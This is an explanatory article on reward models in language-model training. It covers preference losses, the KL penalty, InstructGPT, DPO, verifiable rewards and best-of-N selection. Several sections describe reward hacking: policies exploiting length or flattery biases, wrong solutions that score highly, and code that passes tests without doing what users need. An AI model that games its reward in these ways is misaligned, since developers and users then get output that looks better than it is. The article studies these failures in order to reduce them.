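# Reward models in language-model training, ranking and evaluation, and their unsolved problems

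## What a reward model is and why developers use one

A reward model is a program that scores how good a language model's answer to a prompt is. It is usually a language model itself, with a modified output. Developers fit it to human judgements, or to a substitute for them, and then use it wherever they need more judgements than people can supply. They use it to train language models to produce answers it scores highly, to pick the best of several answers, and to grade finished systems.

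### Why the score has to be learned

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system by trial and error to earn more reward, so someone has to define the reward. In chess, it can be based on the rules of the game. Nobody has a formula for how tactful an email is or how fairly a summary represents an article, and rough substitutes tend to reward the wrong behaviour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. It is hard to define a suitable reward from the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often lead to behaviour that maximises the reward but isn't what anyone wanted.

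People can't hand out the reward themselves at the volume that training needs. The systems that Christiano and colleagues had in mind learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Language models also need a large amount of feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and each training run used 2 million scored answers. For their simplest tasks, they collected about 5,000 human judgements, or one for every 400 answers.

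People also struggle to give the numerical scores that a reward requires. In early trials, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers could not give consistent, fine-grained scores on an absolute scale. Choosing the best of several answers is easier and nearly as informative, and the person choosing only has to recognise good behaviour, not define or demonstrate it. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. About an hour of such choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip.

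So developers collect comparisons on a small sample of answers, fit a function that predicts those comparisons, and let the function score everything else.

### From comparisons to scores

Comparisons are noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues judged sets of four answers themselves, they agreed with one another on the best about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A reward model therefore cannot treat each label as a fact about which answer is better. It needs a rule that turns scores into probabilities, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength $p$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives for two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$:

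$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other.

Fitting the model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives step by step, that is the same as minimising the following loss, averaged over the preference data:

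$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the answer the labeller chose and $y_r$ is the one the labeller rejected. If a pair has scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the model gives the first answer a probability of about 0.82 of winning. If the labeller chose that answer, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the labeller chose the other answer, which had a probability of only 0.18, the loss is about 1.70. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is one minus the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The slope is therefore 0.18 in size for the expected label, which widens the gap, and 0.82 for the surprising label, which narrows it.

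When labellers disagree, these pushes balance at the gap where the model's prediction matches the split. If 82 of 100 people prefer the first answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5. The gap therefore measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better it is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices produces a bigger gap than a large one that divides opinion. For its Llama 2 models, Meta added a term to the loss to favour a wider gap where labellers had marked a stronger preference. According to Lambert, the team dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains from it.

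The formula also implies that labellers stop making mistakes once the gap between two clips' rewards is wide enough, but a tired person can pick the wrong clip at any gap. Christiano and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that one response in ten was random.

### Why only differences carry meaning

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 1.5, so the probability and the loss don't change, and the preference data can't be used to distinguish the new scores from the old ones. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ as equivalent when $r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$, where $f(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Because this difference can vary from prompt to prompt, a score of 2.0 for an answer about cooking and 0.5 for an answer about tax do not show that the cooking answer is better.

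Developers commonly shift and rescale the scores. Ziegler and colleagues set theirs to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over the starting model's answers. This gives training a convenient scale, but it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. That is harmless for training, because equivalent reward functions, meaning those that differ only by a constant for each prompt, lead to the same best policy (the policy is the language model under training), as Rafailov and colleagues prove. It is a bigger problem when someone uses a score as a grade.

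### The forms a reward model takes

The standard reward model returns a single number. Developers take a pretrained language model, add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into a score, and train the resulting model on comparisons with the loss above. The score is easy to optimise, but it comes with no explanation of why the answer received it.

A generative reward model writes its verdict as text. In the version known as LLM-as-a-judge, developers prompt a general language model to compare two answers, briefly explain its choice and end with a fixed label for A, B or a tie. Other developers train a model specifically to judge answers. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) attributes the recent popularity of generative reward models partly to newer models' ability to reason before giving a verdict.

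A process reward model scores each step of a solution. It learns from step labels, typically correct, neutral or incorrect, whereas an outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025), outcome scoring gives high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, while step labels are expensive to gather and sometimes hard to define.

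Rubric-based reward models score an answer against a list of criteria for the prompt. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the criteria, a second marks each as met or not met, and the score is the weighted average of the marks. If three criteria have weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer that fails only the last one scores 5/6. The marks show which criteria the answer failed, and Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, count this among the main reasons for using rubrics.

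These forms overlap. The model that scores a response against a rubric is usually a generative judge, and a judge can work through a solution step by step.

### The training objective and its penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

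The first term is the average score, over prompts $x$ from a training set $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ itself produces. In the second term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Text consists of discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply backpropagate the score's gradient through a sampled answer. They instead use reinforcement-learning algorithms such as PPO and GRPO, which sample answers and make the highly scored ones more likely.

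The penalty for a single answer is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. Suppose training has made an answer 20 times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so a $\beta$ of 0.1 takes about 0.3 points off the answer's score. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training usually adds the reward model's score once, at the end of the answer, but applies the penalty at each token (a word or piece of a word).

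Developers penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model mainly because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on, which were written by the starting model or something close to it. On other answers its scores are guesses, and an algorithm that searches for high scores will find answers whose scores are too high. Ziegler and colleagues added the penalty partly to keep the policy in the range where the scores were valid. The penalty also keeps the answers varied; without it, as Rafailov and colleagues note, the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. And it preserves qualities that the labellers weren't asked to judge. In one set of tasks, people judged only the style of a passage, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

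The objective has an exact solution, which shows what $\beta$ does:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the earlier answers that scored 2.0 and 0.5 are the only two possible, and the starting model gives them equal odds, the best policy gives the first answer 82% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 95% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.5. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds in favour of the first answer are over 3 million to one. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the formula as a case of Bayesian inference, in which the starting model is the prior belief and the score is the evidence that updates it. Under this interpretation, a small $\beta$ means great confidence in the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for $r$, which lets developers train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.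 This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Choosing $\beta$ is hard. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the starting model, so in some experiments they adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2% at a time to keep the distance near a target.

The KL penalty grows as the model moves away from the starting model, whether or not the change improves its answers. If a compliment at the start of every answer raises the score, and the starting model already opened with compliments now and then, adopting the habit adds very little KL. The penalty therefore does little to prevent the model from exploiting reward-model flaws that favor things the starting model already did occasionally.

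### Three jobs for one score

Developers use reward models to train a policy, rank candidate answers and evaluate finished systems. A score that is good enough for one of these uses may not be good enough for another.

A reward model used as a training target has to find useful differences among the policy's own answers, at whatever level of skill the policy has reached. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each score with the group's average, so any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out. But if all eight answers in a group score 1.3, every difference from the average is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if the reward model is excellent at telling good answers from very bad ones. The answers also change as training goes on. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons on the policy's latest output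 and retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. On Reddit posts, one of their two datasets, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time to one trained on a reward model that had seen only the starting model's answers. For the simpler style tasks, the extra collection made little difference.

Ranking does not itself change the policy. A developer samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-N, or keeps the top-scoring answers for further training. Only the top of the ranking matters much. When a developer selects one answer from 64, the reward model can put the other 63 in any order without harm, but a bad answer with an extremely high score will be selected. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of getting an excellent answer, but also the chance of getting a bad one with an extremely high score.

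Evaluating finished systems requires scores that mean the same thing whichever system wrote the answer. Any constant that the reward model adds to all scores for a given prompt cancels when average scores are compared, provided every system answers the same prompts. It doesn't cancel if the prompts differ or if scores are held to a pass mark. Biases that hardly affect the ranking of one policy's answers can also decide a comparison between systems. For example, a reward model may give extra points for length. If one policy writes all the candidates and they are about the same length, each gets the same bonus and their order doesn't change. If a terse system is compared with a wordy one, the bonus may account for most of the difference in their scores.

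The judge used to evaluate a model should also be independent of its training. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate their models with the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained them, because a good result shows that the model fitted those people's judgements, but not whether the judgements captured what mattered. Using one reward model both to train a policy and to grade it has the same problem, and the grading involves no new human judgement.

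### Proxy scores, gold scores and reward hacking

Training and ranking optimise a proxy score, which stands in for quality. To find out whether quality rose, developers need a gold score, which they trust more and have not optimised. It can come from new human judgements or a check against known answers. Because human judgements are expensive, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a second, fixed reward model in place of humans.

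Labellers' choices are the "gold" score for a reward model, but they are themselves a proxy for what users need. The summarising models that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results very much. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, the policy had learned to satisfy that shortcut.

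Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its proxy score in ways the designers did not intend, without improving the quality the score was meant to track. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, and strings of rare tokens that happen to raise a particular reward model's score. This can happen without the policy planning to cheat, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well.

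The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that among the answers people compared, the more careful ones also tended to be longer. A reward model that favours longer answers will then predict the labellers' choices quite well. But once a language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, adding words is easier than adding care, so its answers grow longer but may not become more careful, and the correlation between length and care no longer holds.

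Lambert distinguishes reward hacking from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new ones by the same measure. A policy that has hacked its reward can score just as well on prompts it has never seen. Testing on held-out prompts will not expose the problem if the same reward model does the scoring, so developers need a different measure. Past some point, further gains in the proxy score can lower the gold score, which researchers call over-optimisation. Lambert considers this risk inherent in RLHF, because a learned model of preferences only approximates what people want. Some tasks allow a verifiable reward instead, such as a unit test that a program must pass. This removes the need for a learned reward model, but a program can still pass the test without doing what its users need.

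## Training InstructGPT with a reward model

InstructGPT is a set of models that OpenAI made in 2022 by training GPT-3, its 2020 language model, to do what users asked. OpenAI fitted a reward model to contractors' rankings of answers, then trained the policy, the model that writes the answers, to raise its score from the reward model. Much of the method came from OpenAI's earlier work on a narrower task, summarising Reddit posts.

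### Summaries in 2020

Developers usually trained summarising models to imitate human-written summaries. Under that objective, a made-up fact and a harmless synonym are both departures from the reference text, and the model learns from careless summaries as readily as from good ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, fitted a reward model to them and used PPO to train a policy to score highly on it.

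Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the ones the Reddit posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the learned score 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters' summaries. Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on the score wrote longer summaries. Correcting for this lowered their win rates by about five points. The comparisons also took thousands of hours of labellers' time, and the team could not also collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The result therefore shows that training on a learned preference score beat imitating the Reddit posters' summaries, though imitating better summaries might have done better.

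After Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers liked copied sentences, the team also worked more closely with its own labellers than they had. Researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their choices. Labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

### Demonstrations, rankings and PPO

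GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token of web text, so it often continued a prompt instead of following its instructions. When someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more story-writing exercises. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to fix this with help from about 40 contractors. Most of the prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models on its Playground web page, and the contractors wrote the rest.

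The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Judged by its loss on held-out examples, the model began overfitting after one pass through this data. The team still made 16 passes because more training improved both human ratings and the reward model's scores, and it used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.

Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. Ranking nine answers is much quicker than comparing 36 separate pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily, since each answer appears in $K-1$ of them. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt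 in the same training step prevented this. It also saved computation, because the model could score each answer once and reuse the score in every pair. The loss is the one derived from the Bradley–Terry model, averaged over the prompt's pairs.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy it scored had 175 billion. The smaller model used less compute and avoided the instability that sometimes occurred when training at 175 billion parameters. The team built the reward model from a fine-tuned model and shifted its scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

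In the last step, PPO trained the fine-tuned policy against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts, without human labels. The KL penalty measured the policy's distance from the model trained on demonstrations. This step made the policy worse on some public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. A stronger KL penalty did not restore the lost performance. Mixing in more training on the kind of text used to pretrain GPT-3 recovered much of it, and the models called InstructGPT include this mixed training. For the largest model, this stage took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

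Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

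Many of these judgements came from the contractors whose choices had trained the reward model, an arrangement Ziegler and colleagues had called perilous. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group, who had labelled none of the training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This result rules out the possibility that the model had learned only the tastes of 40 particular people. It is weaker evidence about users in general, because both groups came from the same hiring companies and neither had written the customers' prompts.

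### What disagreement does to a score

The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose data it was trained on. When the team trained it on data from four fifths of the contractors and tested it on the others, accuracy fell to 69.6%, so a few points of its accuracy came from fitting particular contractors' habits.

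The highest accuracy the model could have reached depends on how labellers' disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose a share $q$ of labellers, at least half, favours one answer in a pair. Two labellers chosen at random agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The best possible predictor always picks the majority's favourite, and it matches a random labeller with probability $q$. If every pair is equally contentious, agreement of 72.6% implies that $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect predictor would score 84%. If instead labellers are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is still about 73%, but a perfect predictor would also score only 73%. All other mixtures give a limit between these two. The InstructGPT reward model was therefore between 0 and 11 points below its limit, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to tell where in that range it was. Most of the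 training data can't resolve this either, because most comparisons were labelled by only one person.

More data or a bigger model can't raise accuracy above that ceiling, whatever its value. A reward model that predicted 95% of such labels correctly would more likely have been trained on those labels than have learned something about quality.

Disagreement among labellers limits how well a reward model's score can predict one person's vote. It limits training less, because a score can match the majority's preference on every pair and still mispredict a quarter of individual votes. The policy can also improve a lot despite this disagreement. The same kind of labellers who often disagreed over the training comparisons were fairly united in preferring InstructGPT to GPT-3.

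High agreement doesn't prove that a score is good either, since labellers can share a mistake. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately, and then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that labellers therefore tended to favour hedged answers, and that the reward model learned this preference. If every labeller had followed the instruction in the same way, agreement would have risen without improving the pumpkin answer.

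### Removing the separate reward model

Training InstructGPT meant fitting a reward model, sampling answers from the policy throughout the PPO stage and keeping several large networks running together. DPO cuts this down to one round of ordinary training on the preference pairs. Its derivation starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. To turn the products into probabilities, one has to divide by their sum over all possible answers, $Z(x)$. Nobody can compute that sum for text. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

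$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy $\pi$ under training in place of the ideal one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

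An answer's implied score, $s(y)$, is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more likely the policy has made it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen answer and halving that of the rejected one separates their scores by only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer. A gap of 1.5 requires the ratio of their probabilities to change by a factor of more than 3 million. If that change comes entirely from a chosen answer of 100 tokens, each token needs to become only about 16% more likely.

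Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implied scores rank in the wrong order. Without that weighting, the model could degenerate.

On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4, as the judge, preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. People comparing the two directly chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time, though two people agreed on only 65% of these comparisons. The evidence for dialogue is thinner because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, the pretrained model they had used to build their DPO model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. None of the models tested had more than about 6 billion parameters.

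DPO still learns from people's choices, so it inherits their disagreements and shared mistakes. It also learns only from the answers in its pairs, whereas PPO can generate new answers to unlabelled prompts, as InstructGPT did with its 31,000, and have the reward model score them. Even so, DPO did better than PPO in a first test on unfamiliar material. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimisation, and noted a slight decline late in one of their runs that might have been a case of it.

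### Rewards from fixed checks

The other way to avoid a learned scorer is to use problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero this way, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, the training system ran the code against test cases. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward measured the quality of the reasoning itself, and this training used no human demonstrations.

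GRPO sampled 16 answers to each question. If four are right and the format rewards are equal, the average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

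DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computation and complicated the process. The argument makes sense because a reward model fitted to early answers is less reliable on later ones, while comparison with a known solution stays equally reliable throughout training. DeepSeek could therefore use a very weak KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.001.

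Most of what people want from a language model has no known solution to compare its output with. Contractors classified about 57% of the prompts in the InstructGPT data as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% as classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public tasks, which lean towards tasks that are easy to score automatically. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. This suggests that skill at checkable tasks doesn't produce the behaviour customers want, though the comparison didn't test verifiable rewards, because those models learned by imitation.

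R1-Zero had similar gaps. It wrote poorly outside reasoning tasks, and its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek reduced the mixing with a simple rule that rewarded the share of words in the target language, though this slightly reduced performance. When it built the full R1, the company went back to learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek used its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour longer answers.

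R1's final stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. During this stage, the score on ArenaHard, a test in which GPT-4 judges answers to users' questions, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while the AIME score barely changed. The ArenaHard gain should be discounted somewhat because DeepSeek-V3 had judged the training pairs using ArenaHard's own prompt format, so the reward model had learned a standard close to the one in the test.

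### Training recipes in 2026

Two Chinese developers of open-weight models published detailed recipes in 2026, and both divide the work roughly as R1 did. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report on its model, describes separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general conversation. The reasoning stage covers mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, and each answer receives a pass or fail. Z.ai grades answers with either an evaluation system or a judge model, depending on the subject and the source of the question, so a language model may do the grading even when a question has a right answer. The team removed the KL penalty from this stage to speed up improvement. It also picked problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but stronger models could, which avoids training the policy on groups of answers that are all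 correct. For the agent stage, Z.ai built environments where results can be checked, including more than 10,000 based on real software engineering work.

Z.ai uses a mixture of three kinds of reward for general conversation. Rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. Reward models that score the finished answer give steady signals and make training efficient, but the policy exploits them more easily. Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. *GLM-5* presents the mixture as a way for each kind to offset the others' weaknesses. Z.ai also uses answers by human experts as examples of style, because training on model-written answers alone had tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose.

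DeepSeek has since dropped the standard single-number reward model that Z.ai kept. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it uses rules and test cases for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and a generative reward model guided by rubrics for the rest. The policy itself serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning trains it both to answer and to judge. DeepSeek says this produces robust scores with only a small, varied set of human annotations, because the model can apply its reasoning ability to grading.

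Using fewer human labels is attractive, but it makes training rely heavily on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the verifier's quality. When the judge and the policy are the same network, errors that the model can't recognise in its own answer will probably also escape it when grading.

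The last stage of both recipes uses no reward. DeepSeek trains more than ten specialist models, each with rewards suited to its field, and then trains one final model to match their token probabilities on text that the final model writes. Z.ai does something similar with saved versions of its model from earlier stages, to recover skills that later training had eroded. The rewards still affect the final model through these teacher models, so if a specialist has learned to exploit its reward model, the final model can learn to do the same even though that reward model never scores it.

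## Choosing among sampled answers to mathematics problems

Best-of-N samples N answers from a language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. This can improve the language model's output without further training. Mathematics problems are good for studying the method because a program can check the final answers, which makes it possible to measure how often the reward model picked a correct one.

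### How far selection moves the answers

Best-of-N changes which answers users see, so it amounts to switching to a different policy. A short calculation gives that policy's distance from the original. Rank all the answers the model might give by score, and let $u$ be the share of the model's output that scores no higher than a particular answer. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 on this scale. The best of N samples lands below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. Its density at $u$ is therefore $Nu^{N-1}$, which is also how many times likelier best-of-N makes an answer of that rank. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns. For those answers $\log u$ averages $-1/N$, so

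$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This is about 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 4.99 for N = 400 (a nat is the unit of KL divergence calculated with natural logarithms).

The calculation is exact only when every individual answer has a negligible probability and no two answers share a score. Papers often quoted it as exact in general, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives only two answers, each half the time. Selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples the developer draws. The calculation is close for full written solutions to a mathematics problem, because these rarely repeat, but it overstates how much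 the final answers change. If half of the solutions already reach the right number, getting it right every time moves the distribution of final answers by only 0.69 nats.

Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single sample. With N = 400, a solution the model would write once in a million tries is selected at most once in 2,500 runs. Reinforcement learning has no such cap and can make a rare answer the only one the model gives.

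The reward model scores the selected answer above a fresh sample at most N/(N+1) of the time, as Beirami and colleagues also show. That is 80% for N = 4 and 94% for N = 16. When ties are rare, the win rate is almost exactly N/(N+1) whether the reward model is good or useless, so it is not evidence that the answers improved, which only a gold score can show.

### A verifier for school word problems

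In 2021, large language models still failed at many word problems that a bright middle-school pupil could solve. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released a dataset of 8,500 such problems, called GSM8K, and trained reward models, which they called verifiers, to recognise right solutions. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model, the generator, on human-written solutions to the 7,500 training problems, stopping after two passes because further training made its samples less varied. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier learned to predict those labels after every token, which was harder to learn than a single prediction at the end but led to less overfitting.

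At test time, the generator produced 100 solutions to each problem and the verifier picked one. With 6 billion parameters each, the pair slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that gave one answer per problem. Adding the verifier therefore improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when the training set was small, probably because it memorised the right answers before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues thought this might mean that verifiers often relied on rough signs of quality instead of checking the work.

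Accuracy for the 6-billion-parameter generator and verifier rose until the generator was writing about 400 solutions per problem, and then it fell. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, which a longer search eventually finds. Suppose, as an illustration, that 5% of the solutions to a problem are right, and one in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any right one. A set of 100 samples then has a 99.4% chance of containing a right solution and about a 10% chance of containing one of these high-scoring wrong ones. Increasing the set to 400 samples raises the first chance by less than one percentage point but raises the second to 33%. With 3,200 samples, the second chance is 96%.

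Nobody had trained the generator to fool the verifier. Selection was enough. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, with the best three to five voting out of 100 samples and the best 30 or so out of 3,200. A lone deceptive solution can win a contest for the highest score, but it will usually lose a vote. (Gao, Schulman and Hilton later fitted curves to this kind of rise and fall.)

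Theorists disagree about how serious this flaw is. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the average true reward of the selected answers. It proves that best-of-N suffers from reward hacking when N is large and that, even with an ideal N, it is optimal only if the starting model already gives good answers often enough. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) objects that nobody observes a true numerical reward when all the data are comparisons. It instead measures how often the selected answer beats a fresh one, and assumes only that the reward model puts most pairs in the right order. Under those conditions, best-of-N is optimal with a well-chosen N, though too large an N still causes reward hacking. The paper also gives a modified selection rule whose performance doesn't decay as N grows.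 The dispute matters less for mathematics, because both analyses favour best-of-N with a tuned N when answers are simply right or wrong. But tuning N requires problems with known answers, since the reward model's score keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall.

### Scoring every step

Labels based on final answers reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number, and they don't show where a wrong solution went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared an outcome reward model trained on such labels with a process reward model trained on human judgements of each step. They used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K, and built all their large models from GPT-4.

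Labellers marked each step of a model-written solution as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the data collection they stopped at the first mistake. The training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers mostly saw solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model, because each contained at least one error that the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing them at random.

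The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.25 if one step drops to 0.3. Twenty steps at 0.98 give only 0.67, so the product slightly favours shorter solutions. Using the lowest step probability as the score avoids this bias and worked almost as well.

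When the process reward model chose from 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than majority voting, which returns the most common final answer and needs no reward model. The process reward model's lead grew as the number of samples rose. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy fell slightly with more samples, as the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier had, while the process reward model's accuracy held steady.

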